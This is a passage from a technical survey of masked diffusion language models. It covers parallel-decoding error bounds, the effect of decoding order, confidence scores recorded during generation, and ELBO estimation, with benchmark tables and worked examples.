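The chance that at least one of the $n$ positions holds a token other than the chosen one is below $n\varepsilon$, so the chosen combination has a probability above $1 - n\varepsilon$. Any other combination differs from it in at least one position, so its probability is below $\varepsilon$. The chosen combination is therefore the most probable if $1 - n\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon$, which is the condition above. Applying the same argument after each token shows that greedy decoding, one token at a time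 and in any order, produces the same combination.

Eight tokens at 0.9 pass, because $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. Ten tokens at 0.9 do not, because $11 \times 0.1 = 1.1$. Wu and colleagues also prove that the condition cannot be relaxed in general. A small invented example shows what can happen outside it:

| Phrase | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| heavy rain | 0.4 |
| strong wind | 0.4 |
| heavy wind | 0.2 |

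The most probable first word is "heavy", at 0.6, and the most probable second word is "wind", also at 0.6. Parallel greedy decoding therefore produces "heavy wind", the least probable of the three phrases. If the decoder commits "heavy" first, "rain" becomes the more probable second word, and the decoder produces "heavy rain".

The common threshold of 0.9 is applied to each token separately, regardless of how many pass. If twenty tokens in a 32-token block all have a probability of 0.9, the software commits all twenty, although the theorem no longer covers them and the Fréchet floor for their joint probability is zero. The variant described earlier, which requires more confidence as the number of tokens grows, applies the theorem directly but treats every token as if it were as uncertain as the weakest one. With seven tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.8, it computes $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ and does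 not commit all eight. Kasa and colleagues use all eight confidences. The joint probability is at least 0.73 and no rival can exceed 0.2, so committing them together is safe. On LLaDA, this method raised throughput by up to 37% at comparable accuracy.

The theorem does not determine the joint probability of the chosen tokens. Eight tokens with a probability of 0.9 each satisfy its condition whether their joint probability is 0.20 or 0.90. The theorem also assumes that the model's predictions all come from one consistent joint distribution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that masked diffusion models may not strictly have one, though they expect larger models to come closer. The disagreement between orders described above confirms that these models don't have one.

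### More steps, less error

*Adaptation to Intrinsic Dependence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of error. One is imperfect predictions for single tokens, and the other is parallel decoding, which causes errors even if those predictions are perfect. The second source disappears when no two tokens share a step, as *Sharp Convergence Rates for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) notes in its proof. When tokens do share a step, the size of this error depends on how strongly they depend on each other.

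Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, analyse software that picks positions at random. They measure the error as the average log-ratio between a text's true probability and its probability under the writing process. If the software commits at most $s$ tokens per step, with $s$ a power of two, the error for a text of $L$ tokens is at most

$$\frac{s-1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} I(X_i; X_{-i}) + \varepsilon_{\text{train}},$$

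where $I(X_i; X_{-i})$ is the mutual information between token $i$ and the rest of the text (how much the rest reveals about it) and $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the error from imperfect training. In the two-city language each token fully reveals the other, so both mutual informations are $\log 2$. With $L = 2$ and $s = 2$ the bound is $\log 2$, which is exactly the gap found above. With $s = 1$ it is zero.

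With steps of roughly equal size, doubling their number about halves the bound. Li and Cai also prove a lower bound that matches it up to a constant factor, so in general software that picks positions at random in equal steps can't do much better than this bound.

Choosing positions by confidence can reduce the error from parallel decoding. *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models* (Cai and Li, 2026) studies a rule that keeps committing tokens within a step until their entropies add up to a set limit. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected number of steps grows with the entropy of the text distribution divided by the permitted error, so length hardly matters if the text is predictable. This suggests that a short factual answer, for which the model has few alternatives, should suffer little from parallel decoding. But the guarantee concerns the average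 over all outputs, so a user can't learn from it how wrong the probability of one particular answer is.

### Accuracy at different speeds

Wu and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream at one token per step with the same models under a threshold of 0.9. These are the accuracies, in percent, on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP), with room for 256 tokens and without the stored computations that Fast-dLLM can also use:

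| Benchmark | LLaDA, one token | LLaDA, threshold | Dream, one token | Dream, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| MATH | 33.5 | 33.4 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| MBPP | 29.4 | 28.4 | 56.6 | 53.8 |

Parallel decoding reduces accuracy very little here, apart from a 2.8-point drop for Dream on MBPP. On GSM8K, the threshold let LLaDA commit an average of 3.25 tokens per step, and lowering it to 0.5 raised the average to 7.01. Committing a fixed two, four or eight tokens per step gave lower accuracy at comparable speed, as expected, because a fixed number requires committing tokens even when they are uncertain.

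The loss of quality is much clearer when each step decodes many tokens. *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (Peng, Bezemek and colleagues, 2025) reports generative perplexity for texts of up to 1,024 tokens from MDLM, a small masked diffusion model. This metric measures how improbable the output is under another language model, so lower is better. It was 61.5 with 128 steps (about 8 tokens per step), 72.1 with 64 steps (about 16) and 100.5 with 32 steps (about 32). Human-written text scored 14.8.

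Scores from runs at different decoding speeds are not directly comparable, even if the answers are equally good. For example, if "New" and "York" each have probability 0.5 and always appear together, a perfect model that writes "New York" in two steps gives it a score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the model writes both words in one step, it predicts each without seeing the other, and the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

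### Choosing the order by confidence

Peng and colleagues prove that the usual ELBO need not bound the probability of a text under a confidence-based decoder, and construct a two-token counterexample. In this version, which adds words to their numbers, the first word is "yes" with probability 1/4 or "no" with probability 3/4. The second is independently "sir" or "madam" with probability 1/2 each. Decoding in either order gives "yes sir" a probability of 1/8, so the ELBO also corresponds to 1/8.

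Suppose the software now draws a candidate for each position, commits the one with the higher probability, and redraws the other position. To write "yes sir", it must first draw "yes", which has probability 1/4. Because "yes" has a lower probability than either second word, the software commits the second word, which is "sir" half the time. It must then draw "yes" again when it redraws the first position. The probability of "yes sir" is therefore $1/4 \times 1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/32$, a quarter of the supposed lower bound.

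Peng and colleagues attribute the bound's failure to imperfect models that give a text different probabilities in different orders. In their own numbers, however, both orders give 1/8, so the selection rule alone can break the bound. The rule discards unlikely draws, so they have to occur twice to appear in the output. The bound can also fail when the orders disagree. In the earlier example where the two orders gave 0.40 and 0.27, the ELBO corresponded to 0.329, which is too high to be a lower bound for any rule that uses the second order.

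The exact probability of a text under such a decoder is a sum over all possible decoding orders. The term for each order is the product of the token probabilities and the probabilities that the rule picks each position next. A record of token probabilities lacks the position factors. For "yes sir", it contains 1/2 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/8, and the missing position factor is 1/4.

How much this matters depends on how the software measures confidence. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability of the drawn token when the software samples, as in the example. If the software uses only the highest probability in each distribution, the choice of position no longer depends on the draw and the missing factors are all 1. The ELBO can then fail as a lower bound only because different unmasking orders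 give the same text different probabilities. Turok and colleagues' measurements suggest that the bound holds for LLaDA on average, but it may still fail for individual texts.

Peng and colleagues derive a corrected bound that weights each position according to how likely the decoder is to choose it next. The exact version for greedy decoding takes too much compute for training, because reaching step $k$ of the path takes $k$ forward passes, so they use an approximation that gives the positions the decoder is likely to choose extra weight in the normal loss. On HumanEval, this raised a half-billion-parameter model's score from 18.5% to 20.8% with one attempt per problem, and from 31.1% to 38.4% with ten. The mismatch between training and decoding therefore lowers the score by a fairly modest amount in that setting.

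### What the order does to the answers

The order in which tokens are filled in can matter far more. *DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) tested LLaDA and Dream on generating 512 tokens in a single block, one token per step, which made the independence error zero. It compared the usual confidence order with one based on attention, the weights the network gives to other positions. The attention order first fills the blank that draws most heavily on visible tokens. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored 31.7% with the confidence order and 84.3% with the attention order, and Dream scored 31.1% and 80.2%. Measuring confidence by entropy, or by the margin between the top two tokens, gave no real improvement.

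These differences are so large partly because the confidence order works poorly with a single long block. Frković and colleagues explain that end-of-text tokens get misleading confidences in long blocks, which leads to degenerate orders. The confidence order works much better with the usual blocks of 32 tokens. But the experiment still shows that the same weights can produce mostly right or mostly wrong answers depending on the decoding order.

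Confidence order can help too. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to state the answer before the reasoning. Relative to the normal order, accuracy dropped by up to 67% for the autoregressive Qwen and by at most 14% for LLaDA. LLaDA could leave the answer blank while it filled in the reasoning further down. On average, it committed the whole answer after about 10 of 256 steps on problems that needed a simple addition, and after about 203 on problems with nested operations. When the researchers forced it to write from left to right, the averages were 10 and 13. Waiting did not guarantee a correct answer, since only one was correct in their analysis of the hardest group.

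### High by selection

Yu and colleagues point out that confidence is only a diagnostic in an autoregressive model, because the order of generation is fixed. In masked diffusion, it also determines which tokens the software writes next. The software records a token's probability when it ranks high enough to be selected or passes a threshold, so the recorded values tend to be high.

In the Danube example from the first section, the six probabilities at step 1 multiply to 0.18, while the six the software recorded multiply to 0.63. Some of that increase isn't bias, because later predictions have more text to go on, as they do in an autoregressive model. With a perfect model and one token per step, decoding in order of confidence doesn't inflate the product, since "New York" gets 0.5 whichever word is decoded first.

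The bias comes from errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose there are ten blanks and the top token at each is right 80% of the time, but the model's confidence is 0.7 or 0.9 at random. The highest of the ten confidences will be 0.9 in all but about one in a thousand cases, so the software records 0.9 for tokens that are right only 80% of the time. A threshold has a similar effect over time, because the model predicts any blank below the threshold again at each later step, and a single overconfident prediction is enough to commit it.

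Turok and colleagues found a gap of 0.05 to 0.08 per token between LLaDA's confidence order and the ELBO. This gap is a rough upper limit on how much selection adds for existing texts. When the model writes its own text, the software selects the tokens as well as the positions, so the effect could be larger.

Selection also changes which tokens enter the record early. *Information-Guided Frontier Decoding* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models that take images as well as text, and found that confidence often favours punctuation and formatting, which are easy to predict but give the model little information about the neighbouring words. In one example, committing "Starbucks" made the nearby blanks much less uncertain, "2024" helped moderately, and punctuation hardly helped. In another, committing a full stop sometimes made the correct neighbouring words less probable.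 These individual examples don't show how often this happens, but an average over all tokens gives a full stop as much weight as a name like "Starbucks".

A commit-time record can also miss the model's earlier uncertainty about difficult tokens. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the answer tokens for the hardest arithmetic had a mean confidence of about 0.55 over all steps, against 0.99 for simple additions. A commit-time record keeps only the value from the step when the token is committed, and by then most of the reasoning is in place. That value is the probability of the answer given the reasoning, so it can be high even if the reasoning is wrong.

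### Re-masking breaks the chain

In the plain loop, each recorded probability depends only on tokens from earlier steps. This is no longer true if the software turns committed tokens back into blanks. Suppose a perfect model commits "New" at 0.5 and then "York" at 1. The product is 0.5, which is correct. If the software then blanks "New" and predicts it again given "York", "New" gets a probability of 1. A record that keeps the last commitment for each position, as Vazhentsev and colleagues do, then has a product of 1. The product has risen because each word's probability was computed given the other word, but the text is no more probable than before.

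Keeping every commitment instead of only the last one wouldn't solve this. The same text can arise with no re-masking, one round or many, so its probability is a sum over all these histories. Each history also includes decisions about what to re-mask, which the record of token probabilities leaves out.

WINO, one of the methods that Frković and colleagues tested, adds a second, masked copy of the current block to the input at each step. The copy of a position can't draw directly on the token already there, so its output approximates what the model would predict if that token were hidden. WINO blanks the committed token if its probability in this output is below a threshold, which was 0.8 in most of these tests. To prevent endless loops, WINO always blanks fewer tokens than it has just committed.

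Frković and colleagues found only small benefits when they compared WINO and two similar methods with plain threshold decoding on LLaDA and Dream, using two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. With blocks of 32 tokens, WINO took more time and raised the best accuracy by an average of about 0.4 points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, which is small relative to the statistical error. With blocks of 128, it gained 1.3 and 1.5 points but still did worse than plain decoding with blocks of 32. It helped more when the decoder chose at random which blanks to fill, adding about 3.2% for roughly two extra passes. The large improvements in text quality that Kuleshov and colleagues report for re-masking therefore don't carry over to every model and decoder.

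When WINO blanked a token and predicted it again, it usually chose the same token. This is a problem for a confidence score, because the second prediction is based on more of the text, so the recorded probability changes even though the answer stays the same.

### Temperature 0

Frković and colleagues note that users of masked diffusion models commonly set the temperature to 0, which makes the decoder always take the top token. Decoding is then deterministic, so the same prompt and settings always produce the same text. Strictly speaking, that text has a probability of 1 and every other text has a probability of 0, which makes these probabilities useless as confidence scores.

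Greedy autoregressive decoding is also deterministic, and people still use its sequence probabilities. They interpret the score as the probability that the model would generate the text if sampled at temperature 1. Determinism alone is therefore no reason to reject a score from masked diffusion.

The diffusion score, which is the product of the commit-time probabilities, can also be the exact probability that the sampler writes a given text, even with several tokens per step. This holds if the sampler chooses positions using only the predicted distributions, never re-masks, and draws each token at random from its predicted distribution instead of taking the top one. The visible tokens then determine which positions come next at every step, so only one path leads to any given text.

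However, that probability is a property of the sampler and changes with its settings. With a masked diffusion model, the probability of "New York" depends on how many tokens the sampler commits per step, whereas an autoregressive model gives it a single probability at temperature 1.

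## Probabilities recorded while the text is written

A masked diffusion language model produces a probability distribution for every position at every denoising step as it writes an answer. A user can compute a confidence score from these distributions without running the model again. Such scores differ mainly in which steps they use, and that choice greatly affects how well they work.

### Which step to read

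Write $z_t$ for the partly masked answer that the model reads at step $t$, from the fully masked $z_1$ to $z_T$ at the last step. Let $p_i(v \mid z_t, x)$ be the probability that the model then gives to token $v$ at position $i$. The most direct way to carry over the autoregressive scores is to take every probability from the last step:

$$\text{sequence probability} = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i(y_i \mid z_T, x),$$

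$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_i(y_i \mid z_T, x)\Bigr),$$

$$\text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i(z_T), \qquad H_i(z) = -\sum_{v} p_i(v \mid z, x)\log p_i(v \mid z, x).$$

Low perplexity and low entropy mean high confidence, so one ranks answers by negative perplexity and negative entropy. All three scores come from the final step, when only the last few tokens are still masked, so they are conditioned on nearly the whole answer.

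The commit-time score takes each token's probability from the step $t_i$ at which the software committed it:

$$\text{commit-time score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_i(y_i \mid z_{t_i}, x).$$

Here each token's probability is conditioned on the prompt and the tokens from earlier steps, but not on other tokens from the same step.

One can also average over all the steps. At each step, take the log-probability of the current top token at every position, whether or not that token ends up in the answer:

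$$\text{path average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \max_v p_i(v \mid z_t, x).$$

Replacing the log-probability with $H_i(z_t)$ gives an entropy version. A path average combines predictions conditioned on different contexts, from before any text is written to when the text is nearly finished. For an answer written in blocks, the average runs over the steps in each block and then over the blocks.

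The Danube sentence from the first section shows how far apart these numbers can be. The values below are geometric means per token, and they assume that the model gives every visible token a probability of 1:

| Score | Probability used for each position | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Final-step | from step 3, with four of the six tokens already visible | 0.96 |
| Commit-time | from the step that committed the token | 0.92 |
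| Path average | from all three steps | 0.86 |

### Four models on eight datasets

Most of the evidence about these scores comes from Vazhentsev and colleagues, who tested LLaDA-1.5, Dream, ReFusion and the uniform diffusion model DiffusionGemma. They used four question-answering datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice exams), TriviaQA (short factual questions), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and GSM8K. They also used SamSum and XSum for summarizing chats and news articles, and WMT14 and WMT19 for translating into English from French and German. Each test set had 2,000 items, except GSM8K with 1,319 and SamSum with 819.

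The masked models generated text greedily with Fast-dLLM's parallel decoding, in blocks of 32 tokens for the longer tasks, 5 for TriviaQA and CoQA, and 3 for MMLU. The decoder used the rule that requires higher confidence when more tokens are decoded in the same step, with the limit set to 1, which matches the condition in Fast-dLLM's theorem. This makes the parallel decoding fairly cautious. For example, two tokens can be decoded in the same step only if both have a probability above 2/3.

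To compute PRR, the researchers needed a quality rating for every output. They used accuracy for MMLU and GSM8K, the learned metric COMET for translation, and AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, for the rest. They averaged PRR over the eight datasets:

| Score | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final step: sequence probability | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
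| Final step: perplexity | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Final step: mean token entropy | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Path average: log-probability | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Path average: entropy | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Commit-time score | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The commit-time score is useful but far from reliable, as its PRR is well below 1, the value for the best possible order. It beats every final-step score on all four models and needs no extra forward pass. On ReFusion and DiffusionGemma, though, the entropy averaged over all steps does slightly better. This isn't surprising for DiffusionGemma, because its tokens can be revised until the end, so no single step fixes them.

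More elaborate scores from work on autoregressive models were also weak. Claim-conditioned probability, which accounts for how similar the model's top candidates for a token are, had a mean PRR of 0.09 on LLaDA-1.5 and 0.11 on Dream. RAUQ, which combines token probabilities with attention weights, had means of 0.13 and 0.15.

### The spread over tasks

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the PRRs of the final-step sequence probability and the commit-time score on two of the models:

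| Dataset | LLaDA-1.5, final step | LLaDA-1.5, commit-time | Dream, final step | Dream, commit-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| SamSum | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| WMT14 | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| WMT19 | 0.16 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.53 |
| CoQA | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| TriviaQA | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| MMLU | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

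Sequence probability does best on MMLU, where the answer is a single token. Without MMLU, its mean drops from 0.11 to 0.07 on LLaDA-1.5 and from 0.13 to 0.05 on Dream, so on longer outputs it is barely better than discarding at random. The mean for the commit-time score drops by only about 0.02 on each model.

A one-token answer, as in MMLU, avoids most of the problems of the last two sections because it has no decoding order, no other tokens in the same step and no differences in length. The only step is both the final step and the moment of commitment, so the two scores should be identical, but their PRRs are 0.34 and 0.47 on LLaDA-1.5 and −0.09 and 0.51 on ReFusion. The difference must come from the implementation, such as which positions a score counts or whether it is computed before or after the software fills in the token. The answer area for MMLU has three positions, and on Dream,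 sequence probability (0.71) and perplexity (0.56) rank the answers differently. They would rank them identically if every scored answer had the same number of tokens, which suggests that some scores included extra tokens. The MMLU results are therefore weak evidence for preferring one score over the other.

The commit-time score is clearly better than final-step sequence probability and perplexity, but its advantage over final-step mean token entropy depends on the model and the task. On Dream, entropy beats the commit-time score on XSum (0.15 against 0.11), SamSum (0.25 against 0.03) and MMLU (0.62 against 0.52), and roughly ties with it on WMT14. The commit-time score still leads overall on Dream because it does much better on question answering and mathematics. On ReFusion, the mean PRRs of the two scores are 0.30 and 0.22, or 0.27 and 0.26 without MMLU.

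Summaries are difficult for all of these scores. One likely reason is that a good summary can be worded in many ways, so uncertainty about the next word is a poor indicator of whether the content is right. The wording of a translation can also vary, but much less.

### Why the last step is a poor place to look

Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the weak final-step scores to training, because most diffusion models do not learn to provide sequence-level probabilities. The scores also include probabilities from positions that are already visible, where training gives the output no meaning. If an answer has 64 tokens and the last step fills one of them, 63 of the 64 probabilities come from such positions. The remaining one belongs to a token that the model predicted with the rest of the answer visible.

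In the two-city language, the commit-time probabilities of "New York" are 0.5 and 1, so their product is 0.5. At the last step, "New" is already visible, and if the model gives it a probability near 1, the final-step product is about 1. The model was uncertain only at the first step, when either city was still possible.

When the model commits to a token, that token is still masked, so the model is doing the task it was trained for. Each position also counts exactly once. As the previous section explained, the resulting number ignores dependence between tokens committed in the same step, and choosing positions by confidence biases it upwards. It is still based on real predictions, whereas the final step provides hardly any.

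Li and colleagues provide further evidence that recorded probabilities at visible positions say little at any one step. They had LLaDA solve the GSM8K problems in 128 steps, and at each step they recorded the mean probability over the positions that were already visible. Used as a confidence score, the value from a single step separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance. AUROC averaged 0.519 over the early steps, 0.566 over the middle ones and 0.593 over the late ones. Averaging the record over several steps worked better:

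| Part of the record | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.547 |
| All steps | 0.724 |
| Last 8 steps | 0.731 |
| Steps 97 to 128 | 0.761 |

The path scores were close to 0.999 on average, so only tiny differences separate one answer from another. Averaging probably helps because it cancels some of the noise in individual readings that would otherwise obscure these differences. The low AUROC at the last step is consistent with the other experiment, where final-step sequence probability had a PRR of only 0.09 on GSM8K.

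These path scores include a token's probability only after the software has filled the token in, so they never include the probability with which the model chose it. They are easily confused with commit-time scores, which do use that probability, because both come from the record of the writing process. The comparison contains no commit-time score, so its results are not evidence against one. A separate pass over the finished text reached 0.826. The path averages that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested differ from both kinds of score because they include the predictions at positions that are still masked.

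### Uneven confidence

A mean over tokens cannot distinguish an answer with moderate confidence throughout from one with a few very uncertain tokens among many easy ones. For example, four tokens with probability 0.8 have the same geometric mean as three tokens with probability 1 and one with probability 0.41. The second answer might be more worrying if the uncertain token determines whether the answer is correct.

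*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) studies this unevenness by recording the log-probability of each token as it appears, with one token per step. It compares four decoding orders on four benchmarks and excludes end-of-text tokens from the statistics. On every benchmark, random order had the lowest accuracy and the highest variance of the log-probabilities. The three more structured orders had lower variance, and their accuracies lay within about 1.6 percentage points of a common level. This result links unevenness to bad decoding orders, but it does not yet make the variance a confidence score, because the variance may still be a poor guide to which individual answers are wrong.

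### Using the record to choose between runs

The recorded probabilities can also help choose among several attempts at the same question. This is a different test from PRR, which mostly compares answers to different questions. A score that works well for picking the best of four solutions to one problem might still be a poor guide to which problems the model cannot solve.

In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) run several attempts in parallel and weight each by the product of its commit-time probabilities. When the weights become too unequal, the software drops low-weight attempts and copies high-weight ones. At the end, it returns the attempt with the highest weight. The probabilities count twice, because the model draws tokens from them before the software uses them as weights. The method therefore roughly targets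 a distribution in which a path twice as probable under the model is four times as likely.

With four attempts and a generation length of 256 tokens, average accuracy over two mathematics and two programming benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 52.1% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9% to 56.4% for Dream. The gains on GSM8K were small, at 0.9 and 1.8 points, while Dream gained 6.6 points on the programming benchmark MBPP. These results are good evidence that commit-time probabilities carry information about quality. However, all the runs used a temperature of 1, so some of the gain may come from discarding bad samples that greedy decoding would not have produced.

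### Denoising Entropy

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a score that ignores the chosen tokens and measures how uncertain the model is about the positions it has not filled yet. If $M_t$ is the set of positions still masked at step $t$, the state entropy is

$$h(z_t) = \frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{i \in M_t} H_i(z_t),$$

and the path entropy is its average over the steps,

$$H_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(z_t).$$

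They call the two together Denoising Entropy. Unlike the entropy path average above, it covers only the masked positions, so the nearly certain outputs at visible positions do not dilute it.

In the two-city language, a perfect model starts with an entropy of $\log 2$ at each position. After it fills one, the other has an entropy of 0. The path entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2$, which equals the language's entropy per token. If the software fills both positions at once, the only step has a state entropy of $\log 2$, so the path entropy doubles. Path entropy therefore depends on the decoding speed, as the commit-time score does.

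Path entropy also has a connection to the training loss. If a model's predictions are correct, the average negative log-probability of a hidden token equals the entropy of its distribution. At masking rate $t$, about $tL$ tokens are hidden, so the sum in the loss is about $tL$ times the state entropy. The factor $1/t$ cancels the $t$, and averaging over all masking rates gives

$$\mathcal{L} \approx L \cdot H_{\text{path}}.$$

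For an accurate model, path entropy is therefore close to the negative ELBO per token, but this approximation holds for real texts with random masks. A decoder that fills the positions where the model is most confident produces partly masked texts that are easier to predict than randomly masked ones and that contain text the model generated.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether path entropy tracks the quality of text. They generated thousands of texts of 1,024 tokens with the small model MDLM, using between 32 and 1,024 steps, and measured the perplexity of each text under GPT-2 Large. The logarithm of perplexity rose almost linearly with path entropy. The number of steps may explain part of this relationship, since using more steps lowers both. Low perplexity under GPT-2 also doesn't indicate that a text is correct. When Vazhentsev and colleagues used GPT-2 perplexity to rank the answers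 of LLaDA-1.5, the mean PRR was only 0.05.

There are two ways to select paths with low entropy. The simpler one completes several runs and keeps the one with the lowest path entropy. The other checks the state entropy at regular intervals while the runs are in progress, drops runs with high entropy and copies those with low entropy. For MDLM with 256 steps and four runs, perplexity fell from 68.5 to 52.3 with the first method and to 47.7 with the second. On reasoning and planning tasks, the researchers applied both methods to LLaDA with PC-Sampler, a decoder that takes a token's position into account as well as its confidence. With five runs per problem, the accuracies in percent were:

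| Benchmark | One run | Lowest path entropy | Selection during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| MATH500 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 28.6 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 36.3 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| Sudoku | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

Accuracy improves a lot only on Countdown. Still, selecting by entropy worked better on Countdown and Sudoku than taking the most common answer from the same number of runs, which raised accuracy by only 1.0 point on Countdown and lowered it by 0.8 points on Sudoku. Computing the entropy requires no extra forward pass, but selecting among five runs requires generating all five.

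Selection by state entropy scores an unfinished answer by its remaining blanks, so a good run can score badly because the hard part is still to come. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (2026) avoids this by ranking unfinished runs by the likelihood of the choices already made, which the product of commit-time probabilities also measures.

The lowest entropy is not always the best. Chen and colleagues prove that if the average path entropy of generated text differs from that of real text, in either direction, the two distributions must differ by at least an amount that grows with the square of the gap. In practice, a greedy search for low entropy gave much lower perplexity but less varied text. When a model gets stuck in a loop, for example, each repetition is easy to predict from the last, so the path entropy is low and the commit-time score is high even if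 the answer is useless.

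## Estimating the likelihood of a finished text

One can also score a finished text by running the model over it, without a record of how the text was generated. The text can therefore come from a person or another model. With random masking, this gives an estimate of the ELBO, the lower bound on log-probability that masked diffusion models are trained to maximise. It requires extra forward passes, and the estimate is noisy because the masks are random.

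### Hiding tokens at random

Nie and colleagues give the standard procedure. To score an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

1. Draw a whole number $\ell$ from 1 to $L$, with every value equally likely.
2. Pick $\ell$ of the answer's tokens at random and replace them with masks.
3. Run the model once and add up the log-probabilities of the true tokens at the masked positions.
4. Multiply the sum by $L/\ell$.
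5. Repeat all this $n$ times and average the results.

As a formula, with $H_m$ for the set of positions hidden in draw $m$ and $\ell_m$ for its size,

$$\hat{B}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{L}{\ell_m} \sum_{i \in H_m} \log p(y_i \mid y_{\text{visible}}, x).$$

The factor $L/\ell$ puts every draw on the same scale. A draw that hides 5 of 20 tokens includes a quarter of the log-probabilities, so its sum is multiplied by four. As $n$ grows, the average approaches the ELBO.

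For "New York" in the two-city language, the ELBO of a perfect model is exactly $\log 0.5$. An estimate from a single random mask gives a probability of 1 if the mask hides one token and 0.25 if it hides both. An estimate of the ELBO can therefore exceed the true log-probability, even though the ELBO itself can't.

An earlier example had an imperfect model that gave a text a probability of 0.40 from left to right and 0.27 from right to left. For that text there are three possible draws:

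| Hidden | Chance | Result | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second token | 1/4 | $2\log 0.8 = -0.45$ | 0.64 |
| First token | 1/4 | $2\log 0.9 = -0.21$ | 0.81 |
| Both | 1/2 | $\log 0.5 + \log 0.3 = -1.90$ | 0.15 |

The weighted average is $-1.11$, which corresponds to 0.329, the same ELBO as before.

The number of blanks reveals the length of the answer, so the estimate concerns the words given their length, unless the scored text includes the end-of-text tokens that follow it. Nie and colleagues also use classifier-free guidance on benchmarks, which replaces each token probability $p$ with $p^{1+w}/p_0^{\,w}$, rescaled to sum to 1. Here $p_0$ is the probability with the prompt masked, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $w = 1$, a token with probability 0.4 given the prompt and 0.1 without it gets a weight of 1.6 before rescaling, while a token with probability 0.5 in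 both cases gets 0.5. Guidance therefore discounts words that are probable whatever the question, which may be useful for a confidence score, but it makes the result the ELBO of an altered model. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a version without guidance for detecting errors.

### How many passes it takes

Each draw needs a forward pass over the whole text, but the draws are independent and can run in parallel. Nie and colleagues find that 128 draws give stable results. A public copy of LLaDA's scoring code, *get log likelihood*, also defaults to 128. According to its comments, one draw is enough for benchmarks with single-token answers, where there is only one token to mask. Vazhentsev and colleagues use 16 draws because 128 usually did not improve error detection and took much longer.

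LLaDA with Fast-dLLM generates about 3.25 tokens per step on GSM8K, so it needs roughly 79 steps to fill 256 positions. If every pass takes the same amount of computation, 16 scoring passes add about 20% to the computation and 128 passes add about 160%. A factual answer of a few words takes far fewer steps to generate, so even 16 scoring passes can take more computation than generating the answer.

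Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. For "New York", the standard deviation of the estimated log-probability is 0.69 with one draw, 0.17 with 16 and 0.06 with 128. A probability estimate one standard deviation off would be 0.42 or 0.59 with 16 draws, and 0.47 or 0.53 with 128.

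The masking method also affects the variance of the estimate. Independent masking, as in training, lets the number of hidden tokens vary by chance. At a masking rate of 0.1, 35% of draws on a ten-token answer hide nothing and waste a pass. Nie and colleagues needed over 1,000 draws for stable results with independent masking, but 128 when they fixed the number of hidden tokens in each draw. For "New York", independent masking has exactly three times the variance of masking a fixed number.

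Most of the remaining noise comes from how many tokens a draw hides rather than which ones. In the table above, the number of hidden tokens accounts for 99% of the variance. Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the variance on 1,000 web texts in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* and found the same pattern. The number matters because the blanks are easy to fill when 2 of 100 words are missing, but mostly guesswork when 98 are.

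The masking rates can be chosen in advance instead of drawn at random. The ELBO is the area under a curve that plots the average scaled log-probability of the hidden tokens against the masking rate. Rojas and colleagues found that this curve has a simple, smooth shape for many texts, with the loss rising ever more steeply as more tokens are hidden. A few well-placed points therefore give the area quite accurately, and the researchers place them using Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for approximating integrals. With three points, the masking rates are about 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89, with weights of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18, and they run one random masking at each rate.

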